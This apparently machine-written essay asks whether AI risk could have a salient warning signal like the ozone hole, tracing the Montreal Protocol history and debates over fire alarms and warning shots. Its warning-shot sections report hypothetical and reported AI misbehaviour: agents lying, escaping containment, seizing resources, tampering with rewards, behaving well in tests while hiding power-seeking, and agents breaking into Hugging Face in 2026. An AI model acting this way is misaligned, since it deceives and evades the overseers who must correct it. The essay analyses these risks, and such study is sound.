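# Whether AI risk can have a salient signal comparable to the ozone hole

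## The ozone hole and its part in the Montreal Protocol

The ozone hole is a seasonal thinning of the ozone layer above Antarctica. British scientists reported it in May 1985, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the chemicals that cause it. Because the treaty followed so soon, the hole has become the usual example of a salient signal, meaning a measurement, image or event that ordinary people notice, understand and remember as a sign of danger. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may also be dangerous on a global scale, but it has no such signal that everyone recognises. Whether it could have one depends partly on what made the ozone hole work as a signal and how much the hole contributed to the treaty.

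### The chemistry and the discovery

Ozone is a gas whose molecules have three oxygen atoms instead of the usual two. Nearly 90 per cent of it is in the stratosphere, ten to fifty kilometres up. According to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), only about three in every ten million molecules of the atmosphere are ozone. Yet it absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, the ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA and can cause skin cancer and cataracts.

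Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that do not burn, poison or corrode, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and the solvents that clean circuit boards. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, at the University of Michigan, worked out that free chlorine in the stratosphere would destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades. They were considering chlorine from rocket exhaust, and the stratosphere seemed to contain hardly any free chlorine. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as the missing source. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can then destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules.

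Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on NASA's satellite measurements, write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that scientists expected total ozone overhead to fall slowly on this theory, by about 1 per cent a decade, which would be too little to distinguish from natural variation for ten years or more.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in the journal *Nature* that September and October ozone levels at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, had dropped to about 40 per cent below those of the 1960s. The Survey had measured ozone there since 1957, always with the same type of ground instrument. Ozone recovered as each southern spring ended and fell again the next year.

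An American satellite had been passing over the same place since 1978 and had also recorded the collapse. Nobody had reliably measured ozone below 180 Dobson units (one unit is a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick, at standard temperature and pressure) before 1983, so NASA's software flagged readings that low as doubtful, but it kept them. The popular explanation for why NASA had not announced the collapse is that the software discarded these readings as errors. Pukelsheim (1990) tried to trace the origin of that story and, in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, reproduced a letter in which Richard McPeters of NASA called it a myth.

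NASA's processing ran about nine months behind, so the team did not see the sudden increase in flagged readings for October 1983 until the summer of 1984. They suspected the instrument and checked it against the only ground station whose data they had, at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300 units. The station's operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew that yet, and the NASA team waited until December 1984 to submit its finding for a conference the following August. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley, but his letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite instruments. A Japanese researcher, Shigeru Chubachi, presented low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984 and attracted little notice. By the end of that year, researchers in three countries had recorded the hole,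 but almost nobody had heard of it. In *What did NASA know?*, a chronology of the episode, Gavin Schmidt (2017) blames poor communication between isolated groups of researchers more than overconfidence in software.

The *Nature* paper did not reach the public either, at least at first. The historian Sebastian Grevsmühl (2017), in *A visual history of the ozone hole*, finds that few news outlets noticed it, although Farman had designed its graphs for lay readers to understand, and the team had compressed the time axis to make the fall in ozone look steeper. NASA's maps drew more attention. Each combined about 140,000 satellite readings into a single view of the southern hemisphere, with contour lines and false colours. Rowland passed one to the *New York Times*, which printed a version on 7 November 1985 in the article where the word "hole" first appeared in public.

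### Why the public understood it

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar asked why ozone caught on with the public when climate change did not. Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, starts from the premise that as specialised knowledge grows, each person lacks a larger share of it, and social convention largely excuses this ignorance. A scientific problem is therefore more likely to catch on if it fits ideas that people already have. Ozone did so through what he calls "bridging metaphors", comparisons from popular culture that convey a technical idea to people who would never study it. The ozone layer was described as a shield with a hole in it. VICE's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse* traces the image partly to Star Trek, whose viewers had seen what happens to a spaceship when its shields go down.

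The other half of Ungar's explanation is the "hot crisis", meaning a sense of immediate, concrete risk that affects everyday life. With ozone loss, the danger was skin cancer, and hairspray, a household product, was part of the cause. In his view, climate change had neither the metaphor nor this sense of immediate risk.

One episode supports him. Donald Hodel, Ronald Reagan's Interior Secretary, suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses instead of asking governments to act. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (Grevsmühl and Briday, 2023) recounts that the idea leaked and newspapers mocked it as the "Ray-Ban plan". Readers could only get the joke if they already knew that the ozone layer protects their skin.

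Still, Ungar was explaining one success and one failure after the fact, and ozone and climate differ in too many ways for two cases to show which difference mattered. For example, cutting CFCs was far cheaper than giving up fossil fuels. Public belief also went well beyond the evidence. The hole opened over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives, and rumours of sheep going blind spread when nobody had measured any increase in UV-B at ground level. A believable link to daily life seems to have been enough to cause public concern.

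### Six features

The case suggests six features to look for in any other candidate signal.

- Measurable: someone can record the sign as a quantity, repeatedly and by an agreed method. Halley Bay had an October average for every year from 1957.
- Visible: people without training can see the sign, or a picture of it. The satellite maps did this, and the British graphs mostly did not.
- Personal: people connect the sign with their own body, family or home, as they connected ozone with skin cancer.
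- Attributable: observers can trace the sign to its cause clearly enough that denial is hard. For ozone the cause was chlorine from CFCs.
- Timely: the sign comes while prevention is still possible.
- Actionable: the sign points to a known remedy that someone can adopt. Companies could stop making CFCs, provided that something else would do their job.

The ozone hole did not have all six when the treaty was signed, and that complicates the usual story about what it achieved.

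### Whether the hole produced the treaty

The usual account is that alarm over the discovery of the ozone hole caused the Montreal Protocol. IISD says the discovery spurred the signatories on. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, the political scientist Peter Haas says the protocol responded fairly quickly to a newly uncovered problem. Robert Reinstein, the alternate chief American negotiator at Montreal, told ADST, which collects oral histories from American diplomats, that the hole was one of the big events affecting the talks.

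The timing complicates this account, because governments began acting to protect the ozone layer before the hole was reported. The United Nations Environment Programme adopted a plan of action on the ozone layer in 1977. That year the US Congress also gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate any substance that might reasonably be expected to harm the stratosphere, and American regulators banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. IISD lists that ban among the reactions to the hole, but the ban came first. In March 1985, two months before the *Nature* paper, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework for cooperation on ozone research. The Montreal treaty is a protocol to that convention.

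Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, offers a more direct challenge. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), his testimony to the US Senate, he said that during the negotiations most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that their models had not predicted and that might have had natural causes. The delegates had little other evidence of harm. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the available readings of ground-level UV-B pointed to a slight fall. In his account, the treaty was a preventive measure based on theory.

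He had reason to tell it this way, because he was arguing for acting on incomplete science, with climate policy in view, and a treaty signed on theory supports that argument better than one signed in a panic. He also got a detail wrong when he told the senators that satellite computers had rejected the data, fifteen years after McPeters had corrected that story. But others support his account of the state of the science in 1987. Schmidt notes that two rival explanations of the hole were still credible in late 1985: that ozone-poor air was welling up from below, and that the solar cycle was responsible. David Fahey, who took part in the 1987 research flights over Antarctica, told Chemnick (2022), in *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*, that countries signed "without knowing for sure" what was causing the hole.

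In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that the hole was caused by clouds that form in the stratosphere in extreme polar cold. Reactions on the cloud particles turn dormant chlorine into a form that attacks ozone once sunlight returns, which would explain why the collapse came in spring and over Antarctica. NASA's aircraft were flying into the hole from southern Chile in the same month that the delegates met in Montreal. The flights settled the matter, but the first results came out about two weeks after the signing. They showed high chlorine and the worst seasonal drop so far. In March 1988 an international review, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had also thinned by small but significant amounts over the populated northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. In Benedick's account, the role of CFCs was beyond dispute only after that report.

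Grevsmühl and Briday accept that scientists had reached no consensus by September 1987, and that negotiators said they had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions. They argue that it still affected the outcome. From late 1985, NASA's images spread through Western newspapers and television, and also circulated among the experts and diplomats. This is good evidence that the negotiators had seen the images, but weaker evidence that the treaty would have failed or been less strict without them. Bhartia and McPeters, who might be expected to credit NASA's maps, write that the hole arguably did not directly influence the signing.

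The record of the American decision points mostly to causes other than the ozone hole. In early 1987 Hodel and several other officials tried to weaken the US position, and the dispute reached the president. Documents obtained by the National Security Archive (2024) show that an analysis by the Council of Economic Advisers broke the deadlock, or helped to break it. In May the Council, which had initially been sceptical of regulation, compared the costs of cutting CFCs with the deaths from skin cancer that the cuts would prevent. It estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would avoid about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs, and that a further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives. This kind of calculation depends on the chain from CFCs to ultraviolet light to cancer, which goes back to the 1974 hypothesis, and can be made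 without a hole over Antarctica.

The State Department also warned that even without a treaty the courts would probably force the EPA to cut CFCs at home, which would put American companies at a disadvantage. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers. Within a week he had initialled every option that State and the EPA supported. The Archive calls what happened that week something of a mystery, and credits Secretary of State George Shultz as well as the economists.

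The ozone hole probably made it harder for governments to abandon the talks, and it may have strengthened the agreement they reached. But it is too strong to say that the hole produced the treaty, because the negotiations were also moving forward for other reasons, and the documented arguments in Washington were about cancer and costs.

### The threshold, and how timely the warning was

Benedick also told the senators that the natural level of chlorine over Antarctica is about 0.6 parts per billion. Chlorine rose above that level for decades as CFCs accumulated, with no observed effect on ozone. Springtime ozone collapsed once chlorine passed 2 parts per billion, more than three times the natural level.

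Ozone measurements alone would have shown nothing wrong during most of the rise in atmospheric chlorine. By the time the Halley Bay measurements gave a clear warning, chlorine had already crossed the threshold for the Antarctic ozone loss, and CFCs last so long that no treaty could bring it back down quickly. By 1988 chlorine stood at about 3 parts per billion and was still rising. Scientists calculated that holding it steady would make the Antarctic loss permanent, and that recovery required a return to 2 parts per billion.

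The hole came too late as a warning about Antarctica, but in time for the rest of the planet. Production of CFCs fell, and the hole has begun to shrink. In the European Geosciences Union article *Discovery to recovery* (2025), Paul Newman of NASA and the University of Maryland says that the 2025 hole would have been over a million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 25 years earlier. IISD expects full recovery above Antarctica only later this century.

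### When substitutes became available

Accounts differ on whether industry already had replacements for CFCs, as people who call ozone an easy problem often say. Solomon, speaking to Chemnick, recalls the American side telling the Europeans that it had substitutes. Benedick says the treaty's targets were at first beyond the best available technology, and that the chemical industry began racing to find substitutes after the signing. Grevsmühl and Briday say research on substitutes had advanced only slightly by the mid-1980s.

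Most of the disagreement arises because they are describing different uses of CFCs. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, and American shoppers had started to avoid CFC aerosols in the 1970s. Replacing them in refrigeration and air conditioning was hard. Robert Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, a study of the companies involved, reports that DuPont, the largest producer, spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the work in 1986. One partial replacement, now called HCFC-22, was already in production, but it also harms ozone, though less than CFCs do. In 1988 observers did not expect the main long-term candidate for refrigerators, HFC-134a, to be available on a commercial scale before 1993, but in 1989 DuPont promised production by the end of 1990.

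In 1987 the American companies had promising candidate substitutes for the difficult uses but few finished products. They were ahead of some rivals. Reinstein recalls that the British producer ICI did not yet have its substitutes, which in his view turned part of the negotiation into a trade dispute. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986, but it backed only a cap on future growth, which was much weaker than the 50 per cent cut that governments agreed the next year. That may be why some historians say the big American firms supported a treaty in 1986 and others say they resisted one until the last months.

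### The hole scored on the six features

The table shows how the ozone hole rates on each feature at three points: when the British paper was published, when the treaty was signed and when the Ozone Trends Panel reported.

| Feature | May 1985 | September 1987 | March 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Yes: 27 years of readings at Halley Bay | Yes: satellites show the same collapse | Yes: an international review of all the records |
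| Visible | Barely: graphs in a scientific journal | Yes: coloured maps in newspapers and on television | Yes |
| Personal | In theory, through skin cancer | Yes in the public mind, with no measured rise in UV-B | More so: ozone has thinned over populated countries |
| Attributable | Suspected | Still in dispute | Yes |
| Timely | Too late to prevent the hole, in time to limit wider loss | The same | The same, with chlorine still rising |
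| Actionable | Partly: spray cans can do without CFCs | Partly: other substitutes are in development | Increasingly: producers are testing substitutes together |

When the Montreal Protocol was signed, the ozone hole had strong public appeal as a warning, but the evidence for what caused it was still weak, and that evidence matters most in an argument with an unwilling government or company. This fits the rest of the evidence. The hole's clearest effect was on public urgency, starting with the maps of late 1985. It also had a real but secondary effect on the first treaty, though historians still disagree about how large that effect was.

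The ozone hole probably mattered most when governments later tightened the treaty. The 1987 treaty covered eight chemicals and cut CFCs by half. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase CFCs out completely, and over the years they extended the list to more than 90 substances. By 1990 they had proof of what caused the hole and knew that a 50 per cent cut would not close it. Bhartia and McPeters, who are doubtful about the hole's role in the signing, are sure that its discovery greatly influenced the public and policymakers in accepting the phase-out. The hole was not the only influence, however. Falkner argues that the pace of the phase-out depended on the availability of substitutes, since governments never seriously considered developing any themselves and had to rely on what the companies told them was feasible.

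### Three terms for the AI case

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or permanently ends human control over the future, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It is one way a catastrophe could happen, though mild cases may do no harm. An AI agent is an AI model that acts on its own over many steps, for example by running code or using websites, whereas a simple chatbot only writes replies.

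## Indicators, fire alarms and warning shots

People who say AI risk needs its own ozone hole may want a number to track, a frightening event, or a moment after which they can express worry without being ridiculed. Four terms help distinguish these.

### Four definitions

An indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly because they expect it to change as a danger grows or shrinks. The average October ozone level at Halley Bay was one. An indicator can change for years without anyone outside the field hearing about it.

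In 2017, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used "fire alarm" to mean a sign that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is socially acceptable. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a larger danger to come. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *Preparing for a warning shot*, for example, reserves it for public displays of misalignment that do not threaten humanity's existence. A terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's help would count under the wider definition but not under the narrower one, because the chatbot would have done what its user wanted.

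A risk awareness moment is a point after which the people whose agreement matters are so concerned about extreme AI risks that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. The cause can be anything, including an accident, a book, a speech or a slow change of opinion. Which people matter depends on the measure. A safety agreement between AI companies might only require their leaders to be worried, but a national law requires people in government to be worried, and perhaps voters too.

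One event can fit several of these categories or only one. If a company catches its model misbehaving, fixes the fault and hears no more about it, the incident may be a warning shot but not a risk awareness moment.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought it was too early to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. He suspected they were counting on some future event to make it clear to everyone when to start.

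1. People who see an ambiguous sign of danger hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. They mistake this reluctance for doubt about the danger.
2. Each of them checks how the others are reacting, sees calm faces and feels reassured, although the others are doing the same.
3. A fire alarm breaks the deadlock. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so nobody loses face by leaving.
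4. No development in AI short of AGI itself will have this effect.
5. Anyone who waits for such a development will therefore wait too long, and should decide on the ambiguous evidence available now.

The claim that no AI development can serve as an alarm needs the most support. Yudkowsky argued first that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first such reaction.

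AI achievements are also ambiguous. When a computer does something that seemed to require general intelligence, either AI has advanced or the task was easier than people thought. Yudkowsky believed that Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, worried him more because its methods were more general, but he accepted that others could dispute this.

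Finally, he looked at what sceptical researchers said would convince them that AGI was near: seeing how to build it with existing tools, no longer finding their own work difficult, or finding an AI impressively clever in conversation. He thought these conditions would hold only once AGI had more or less arrived.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's evidence about embarrassment comes from an experiment in Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Participants sat in a small room filling in a questionnaire, alone or in groups of three. After a few minutes, the experimenters let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror.

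According to a textbook chapter from Lumen Learning, people on their own noticed the smoke in about five seconds, whereas the first person in a group to notice took more than twenty. Within four minutes, 75 per cent of those on their own had reported it, but only one of the eight groups had. Only three groups reported it at all, even after smoke had filled the room. In another version, each participant sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and only 10 per cent reported it.

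A group of three should be more likely than one person to report the smoke. If each member independently had a 75 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them would was 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6 per cent. About 98 per cent of groups should therefore have reported it, but only 38 per cent did.

Eight groups is a small sample, but the general finding does not depend on them. Lumen Learning also describes a 2011 review by Peter Fischer and colleagues, covering more than 105 studies and 7,500 participants, which confirmed that people tend to help less when others are present.

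Embarrassment may not be the reason. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, points out that the participants who stayed in the room said they had decided there was no fire, and did not report feeling embarrassed. Some took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suspected a "truth gas" that would make them answer honestly. People may not know their own motives, but Latané and Darley themselves leaned towards the view that calm companions make a danger look harmless.

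Another of their 1968 experiments suggests that embarrassment is not the whole explanation. Participants sat in separate rooms and heard someone over an intercom apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear, 85 per cent tried to help, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed that four others could. Participants had less reason to worry about looking foolish, because the others could not have seen them overreact. They may have assumed that someone else would act.

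The bystander effect also shrinks when the danger is obvious. The British Psychological Society reports an earlier experiment by Fischer's team in which a man became violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help, against 6 per cent of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* says the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, citing security-camera footage from three countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten incidents.

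So a group may act on an unmistakable danger without any alarm. This does not help much if Yudkowsky is right that the signs of danger from AI will stay open to dispute, because groups handle ambiguous signs worst.

### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that people act less on a risk when others are watching. She doubts that fire alarms solve this problem, or that people need them before they act.

In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with unconcerned actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily once a person in a vest told them to. Grace also mentions a 1979 fire in a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving. She is not sure how well the evidence supports this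 explanation for the deaths.

These are demonstrations and anecdotes, and a room of actors is a harder test than a room of strangers. But they still undermine the idea that fire alarms create common knowledge. If people know that others sometimes ignore fire alarms, hearing one cannot assure them that everyone will think it reasonable to leave.

Grace thinks that when alarms do work, it is for more ordinary reasons. They wake people up, they make an unbearable noise, and in places like university dormitories the authorities get annoyed with anyone who stays inside. They also give a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement. Most of these effects come in degrees, and some already exist for AI. For example, someone who worries about AI can cite the finding that the median machine-learning researcher puts the chance of extinction, or something equally bad, at about 5 per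 cent.

She also argues from history that people became concerned about the ozone layer, climate change and genetic engineering without any single event that made concern respectable. She describes a gradual process in which one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another agrees, and somebody goes to look. Ozone supports her argument because the United States banned CFC spray cans before the ozone hole was discovered. The closest thing to an alarm she finds is a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supporting the theory of ozone depletion.

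These cases show that people can act without an alarm, but not that they will act in time. Climate policy has been slow, and Grace herself admits that the usual process does not look obviously good enough for AI. She therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky less than it first seems. Both think that fear of looking frightened may make society less careful than it should be. Grace expects evidence and discussion to reduce this fear gradually, whereas Yudkowsky expected people to remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end. Worry about AGI has become much more respectable since then, which supports Grace's view. But Yudkowsky did allow that the signs might become blatant shortly before AGI arrived, so this change is consistent with his view if AGI is now close.

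Grace also observes that fire alarms are human inventions. Engineers decide how much smoke sets one off, and institutions decide beforehand what people should do when it rings. She raises the possibility of an alarm that would sound when a company developed a particular new model and stop only after the authorities had checked that the model was safe. In her view, Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI were more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for the judgement.

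### Why warning shots may come late or change little

An event can be strong evidence of danger whether or not it makes worrying socially acceptable. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "warning shots" to mean cases where people notice and correct misaligned power-seeking in fairly weak AI systems. His examples include AI agents that lie to people, break out of contained environments, gain access to resources without permission or tamper with their own reward signals. He thinks we will probably see such cases if misalignment is a real problem, because weak systems are worse at predicting which behaviour people will detect.

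Carlsmith quotes Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and would presumably not go on building systems that keep failing. Carlsmith thinks relying on this would be too optimistic.

Warning shots are most useful early, when systems are weak and easier to control and researchers have longer to respond. But the most worrying behaviour is acting well in tests while planning to seek power after release, which requires a system sophisticated enough to understand itself, the people testing it and the difference between a test and real use. The most informative warnings may therefore come late, with little time to act on them if capabilities are rising quickly.

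Warning shots may also become rarer as systems improve, even if nobody has solved the underlying problem. A more capable system can better judge which misbehaviour people would detect. Its developers might then see fewer incidents and conclude that they had fixed the fault, or that earlier models had misbehaved only because they were stupid. In a footnote, Carlsmith raises the extreme possibility that an AI agent needs much the same understanding to see the benefits of power as it does to avoid detection. The period of open misbehaviour could then be very short, or might never occur.

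Even a clear warning may not lead to a solution. Developers who penalise a model for lying may teach it only to avoid the lies they can detect. Some companies and governments may also carry on with systems that everyone knows are flawed, because they think the risk is lower than others do or want the profit or military advantage. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He accepts that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to attribute.

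The extreme possibility he raised has not come true. AI agents have openly done several of the things on his list, most notably when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption that there would be no meaningful warnings already looks weaker, and that almost nobody is planning how to respond to warnings, especially ambiguous ones.

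Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are less hopeful. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it. Any warning would have to come from a much weaker AI, they argue, so people might draw the wrong lesson. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might call for faster work on AI that defends against pandemics. This argument still applies after the incidents of 2026 because it allows for warnings and concerns how people interpret them.

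### Gwern's objection

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event, rather than something they can simply observe. By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or it would be called a disaster, so one person can see a sign of worse to come where another sees a minor bug that the developer has already patched. On this view, people who promise to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot haven't said which events would convince them.

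Early failures are especially easy to dismiss. A weak system that tries to threaten or manipulate people will do it badly, and the result may be funny, like a small child threatening to kill someone. Adults can laugh at the child because they know nearly all children grow out of it, but nobody has the same assurance about AI. Branwen's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot whose threats became an internet joke.

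People interpret near misses in the same two ways. Some cite the times commanders almost ordered nuclear attacks during the Cold War as proof of how great the danger was, and others as proof that the system worked. In industry, staff get used to faults that have not yet caused harm, which accident researchers call normalisation of deviance. That is why investigators of plane crashes and factory explosions so often find that people had ignored a string of warnings.

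Branwen is right that people often use the term "warning shot" circularly, but they do not have to. Carlsmith defines a warning shot by what the AI system does, so two people can agree that one has occurred and still disagree about what it means. Someone waiting for a warning shot could avoid the circularity by saying beforehand what behaviour would count as one.

### Criteria for a warning shot that works

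In 2026 a group of advocates for an immediate halt to frontier AI development (work on the most capable general systems) proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. Some of these criteria match the six features taken from the ozone case.

| Criterion | What it requires | Nearest of the six features |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | None |
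| Timely | It comes while an effective response is still possible | Timely |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Visible and personal |
| Sudden | People feel the effects within a short period | None |
| Unexpected | The audience had not already allowed for it | None |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Attributable |
| Producing backlash | People turn against further AI development | None |
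| Response available | A policy is ready and has well-placed advocates | Actionable |

"Measurable" has no counterpart because a single event can persuade people without being part of a series. "Attributed to AI" is a looser test than "attributable", since it depends only on what people believe. An event could pass it even if AI had little to do with the harm, though any resulting support might not last once the event was investigated.

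Most importantly, a warning shot can also produce a backlash. Harm from AI can become an argument for more AI, as in the case of the biological weapon that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, whereas the ozone hole led nobody to argue for more CFCs.

The advocates apply their criteria to a pandemic, several military uses of AI and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A pandemic would be visceral and sudden, but scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and it would be even harder to show that AI had helped someone design a virus. AI would probably also help with the response, which would weaken any backlash. Footage of armed robots is frightening, but people have grown used to each new step, and a country whose soldiers are dying may welcome machines to replace them.

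Cyberattacks show how much disruption to daily life matters. In 2015 attackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage but led to panic buying and queues at petrol stations. The advocates expect AI to play a part in the next such attack, and they expect people to respond by buying AI for defence.

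They conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response, and that governments should not wait for one. But they want a halt to the development of superintelligence, so by their standard a warning shot that led only to compulsory safety testing might count as a failure. They have not yet applied the criteria to large job losses, or to an AI system that escapes human control, which is closer to what Carlsmith has in mind. They also accept that good policy might come from many smaller steps instead of a single event.

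All of this assumes that people can agree on what has happened. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that this is now doubtful, because different political groups learn about the world through different algorithms.

### The definitions applied to ozone and ChatGPT

The ozone hole was a late indicator, because it appeared only after chlorine had passed the threshold. It was not a fire alarm in 1985, since people were still disputing its cause and the need for controls two years later. The Ozone Trends Panel's report of March 1988 was closer to a fire alarm. It was the kind that Grace thinks people have to build, because recognised experts took responsibility for saying that the danger was real.

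The ozone hole was a warning shot for people who already suspected that CFCs were depleting ozone. For others, Branwen's objection applies, because low ozone readings alone did not show what caused them. But the hole was harder to dismiss than a near miss, since the damage had already happened and came back every spring. A risk awareness moment has no obvious date here, because governments acted in steps, some before anyone had reported the hole.

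OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 meets several of the eight criteria: it was sudden, most people had not expected it, and AI was clearly responsible. But it produced little backlash, and rival companies hurried to build their own chatbots. The release was not an indicator, because it was a single event that did not measure anything. It was also not a warning shot in Carlsmith's sense, because it surprised people by how well the product worked.

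The response to ChatGPT, a possible fire alarm, partly supports both Yudkowsky and Grace. ChatGPT seemed clever in conversation to a great many people, which was one of the conditions sceptical researchers had set, yet experts still disagreed about whether AGI was near, as Yudkowsky had predicted. In Grace's favour, the subject became much less embarrassing to discuss, and by the middle of 2023 leading researchers and the heads of AI companies had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. The episode most closely resembles a partial risk awareness moment, in which officials and the public became more concerned, but not enough to make a measure as drastic as a halt to AI development politically possible.

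## The Keeling curve, the Doomsday Clock and COVID case counts

The Keeling curve of carbon dioxide in the air, the Doomsday Clock and the daily count of COVID-19 cases are among the few indicators that have become famous. The Keeling curve comes from instrument measurements, a committee sets the Doomsday Clock, and the COVID-19 count was a tally of positive tests. Each reached millions of people who never read a scientific paper, so they give some idea of what a famous number for AI risk could achieve.

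### A line drawn by instruments

Charles David Keeling, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began measuring carbon dioxide (CO2) in 1958 at an observatory high on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. His first reading, on 29 March, was 313 parts per million (ppm), according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). That means 313 molecules of CO2 in every million molecules of dry air. The measure uses dry air because water vapour dilutes the other gases by a varying amount.

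The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has run its own instruments there since 1974. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) describes the procedure. A tube draws in air from the top of a 38-metre tower, and a cold trap freezes out the water. The air then flows into a chamber lined with mirrors, where a laser beam bounces back and forth. When the laser switches off, a detector measures how quickly the light fades. CO2 absorbs some wavelengths and not others, so the difference in fading time between two wavelengths gives the amount of CO2. The instrument measures a reference gas every hour as a check, and about every two weeks NOAA recalibrates it with five cylinders of known CO2 content.

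NOAA leaves most hours out of the published CO2 average, and in 2014 it used only 38 per cent of the year's hours. It excludes hours when the readings vary a lot, as well as the many afternoon hours when wind blowing up the mountain brings air from which plants have removed some CO2. It keeps the excluded readings and flags them, much as NASA did with its low ozone values.

Scripps still takes separate measurements, with its own calibration and its own rules for choosing which hours of data to use. From 1974 to 2019 its monthly averages differed from NOAA's by 0.07 ppm on average, and Tans and Thoning put the accuracy of the record at better than 0.2 ppm. In May 2026 Scripps recorded 432.0 ppm and NOAA 432.3 ppm. The rise since Keeling's first reading is therefore several hundred times larger than the likely error. CO2 peaks each May and falls as northern plants grow over the summer. The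 October 2026 average was 426.69 ppm, 1.82 ppm more than a year earlier, according to EcoPortal's *La NOAA registra un récord en el ritmo de crecimiento del CO₂* (2026).

The line is also getting steeper. CO2 rose by about 1.6 ppm a year in the 1980s and by 2.5 ppm a year from 2016 to 2025, according to NOAA figures in Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026). Governments have signed several climate treaties since the 1980s, but none has been as effective as the phase-out of CFCs.

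### Why the Keeling curve did not lead to a similar treaty

One explanation is that people cannot connect the number with anything they know. Kearney (1994) argued in *Understanding Global Change* that nobody can feel a small rise in average temperature amid ordinary weather, and that the scale of the problem makes any one person's efforts seem pointless. Nuclear war is abstract too, but people can picture a mushroom cloud. In one survey, 79 per cent of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect by 1989. But in another researcher's in-depth interviews, members of the public partly confused it with ozone depletion, and few linked it to their own energy use.

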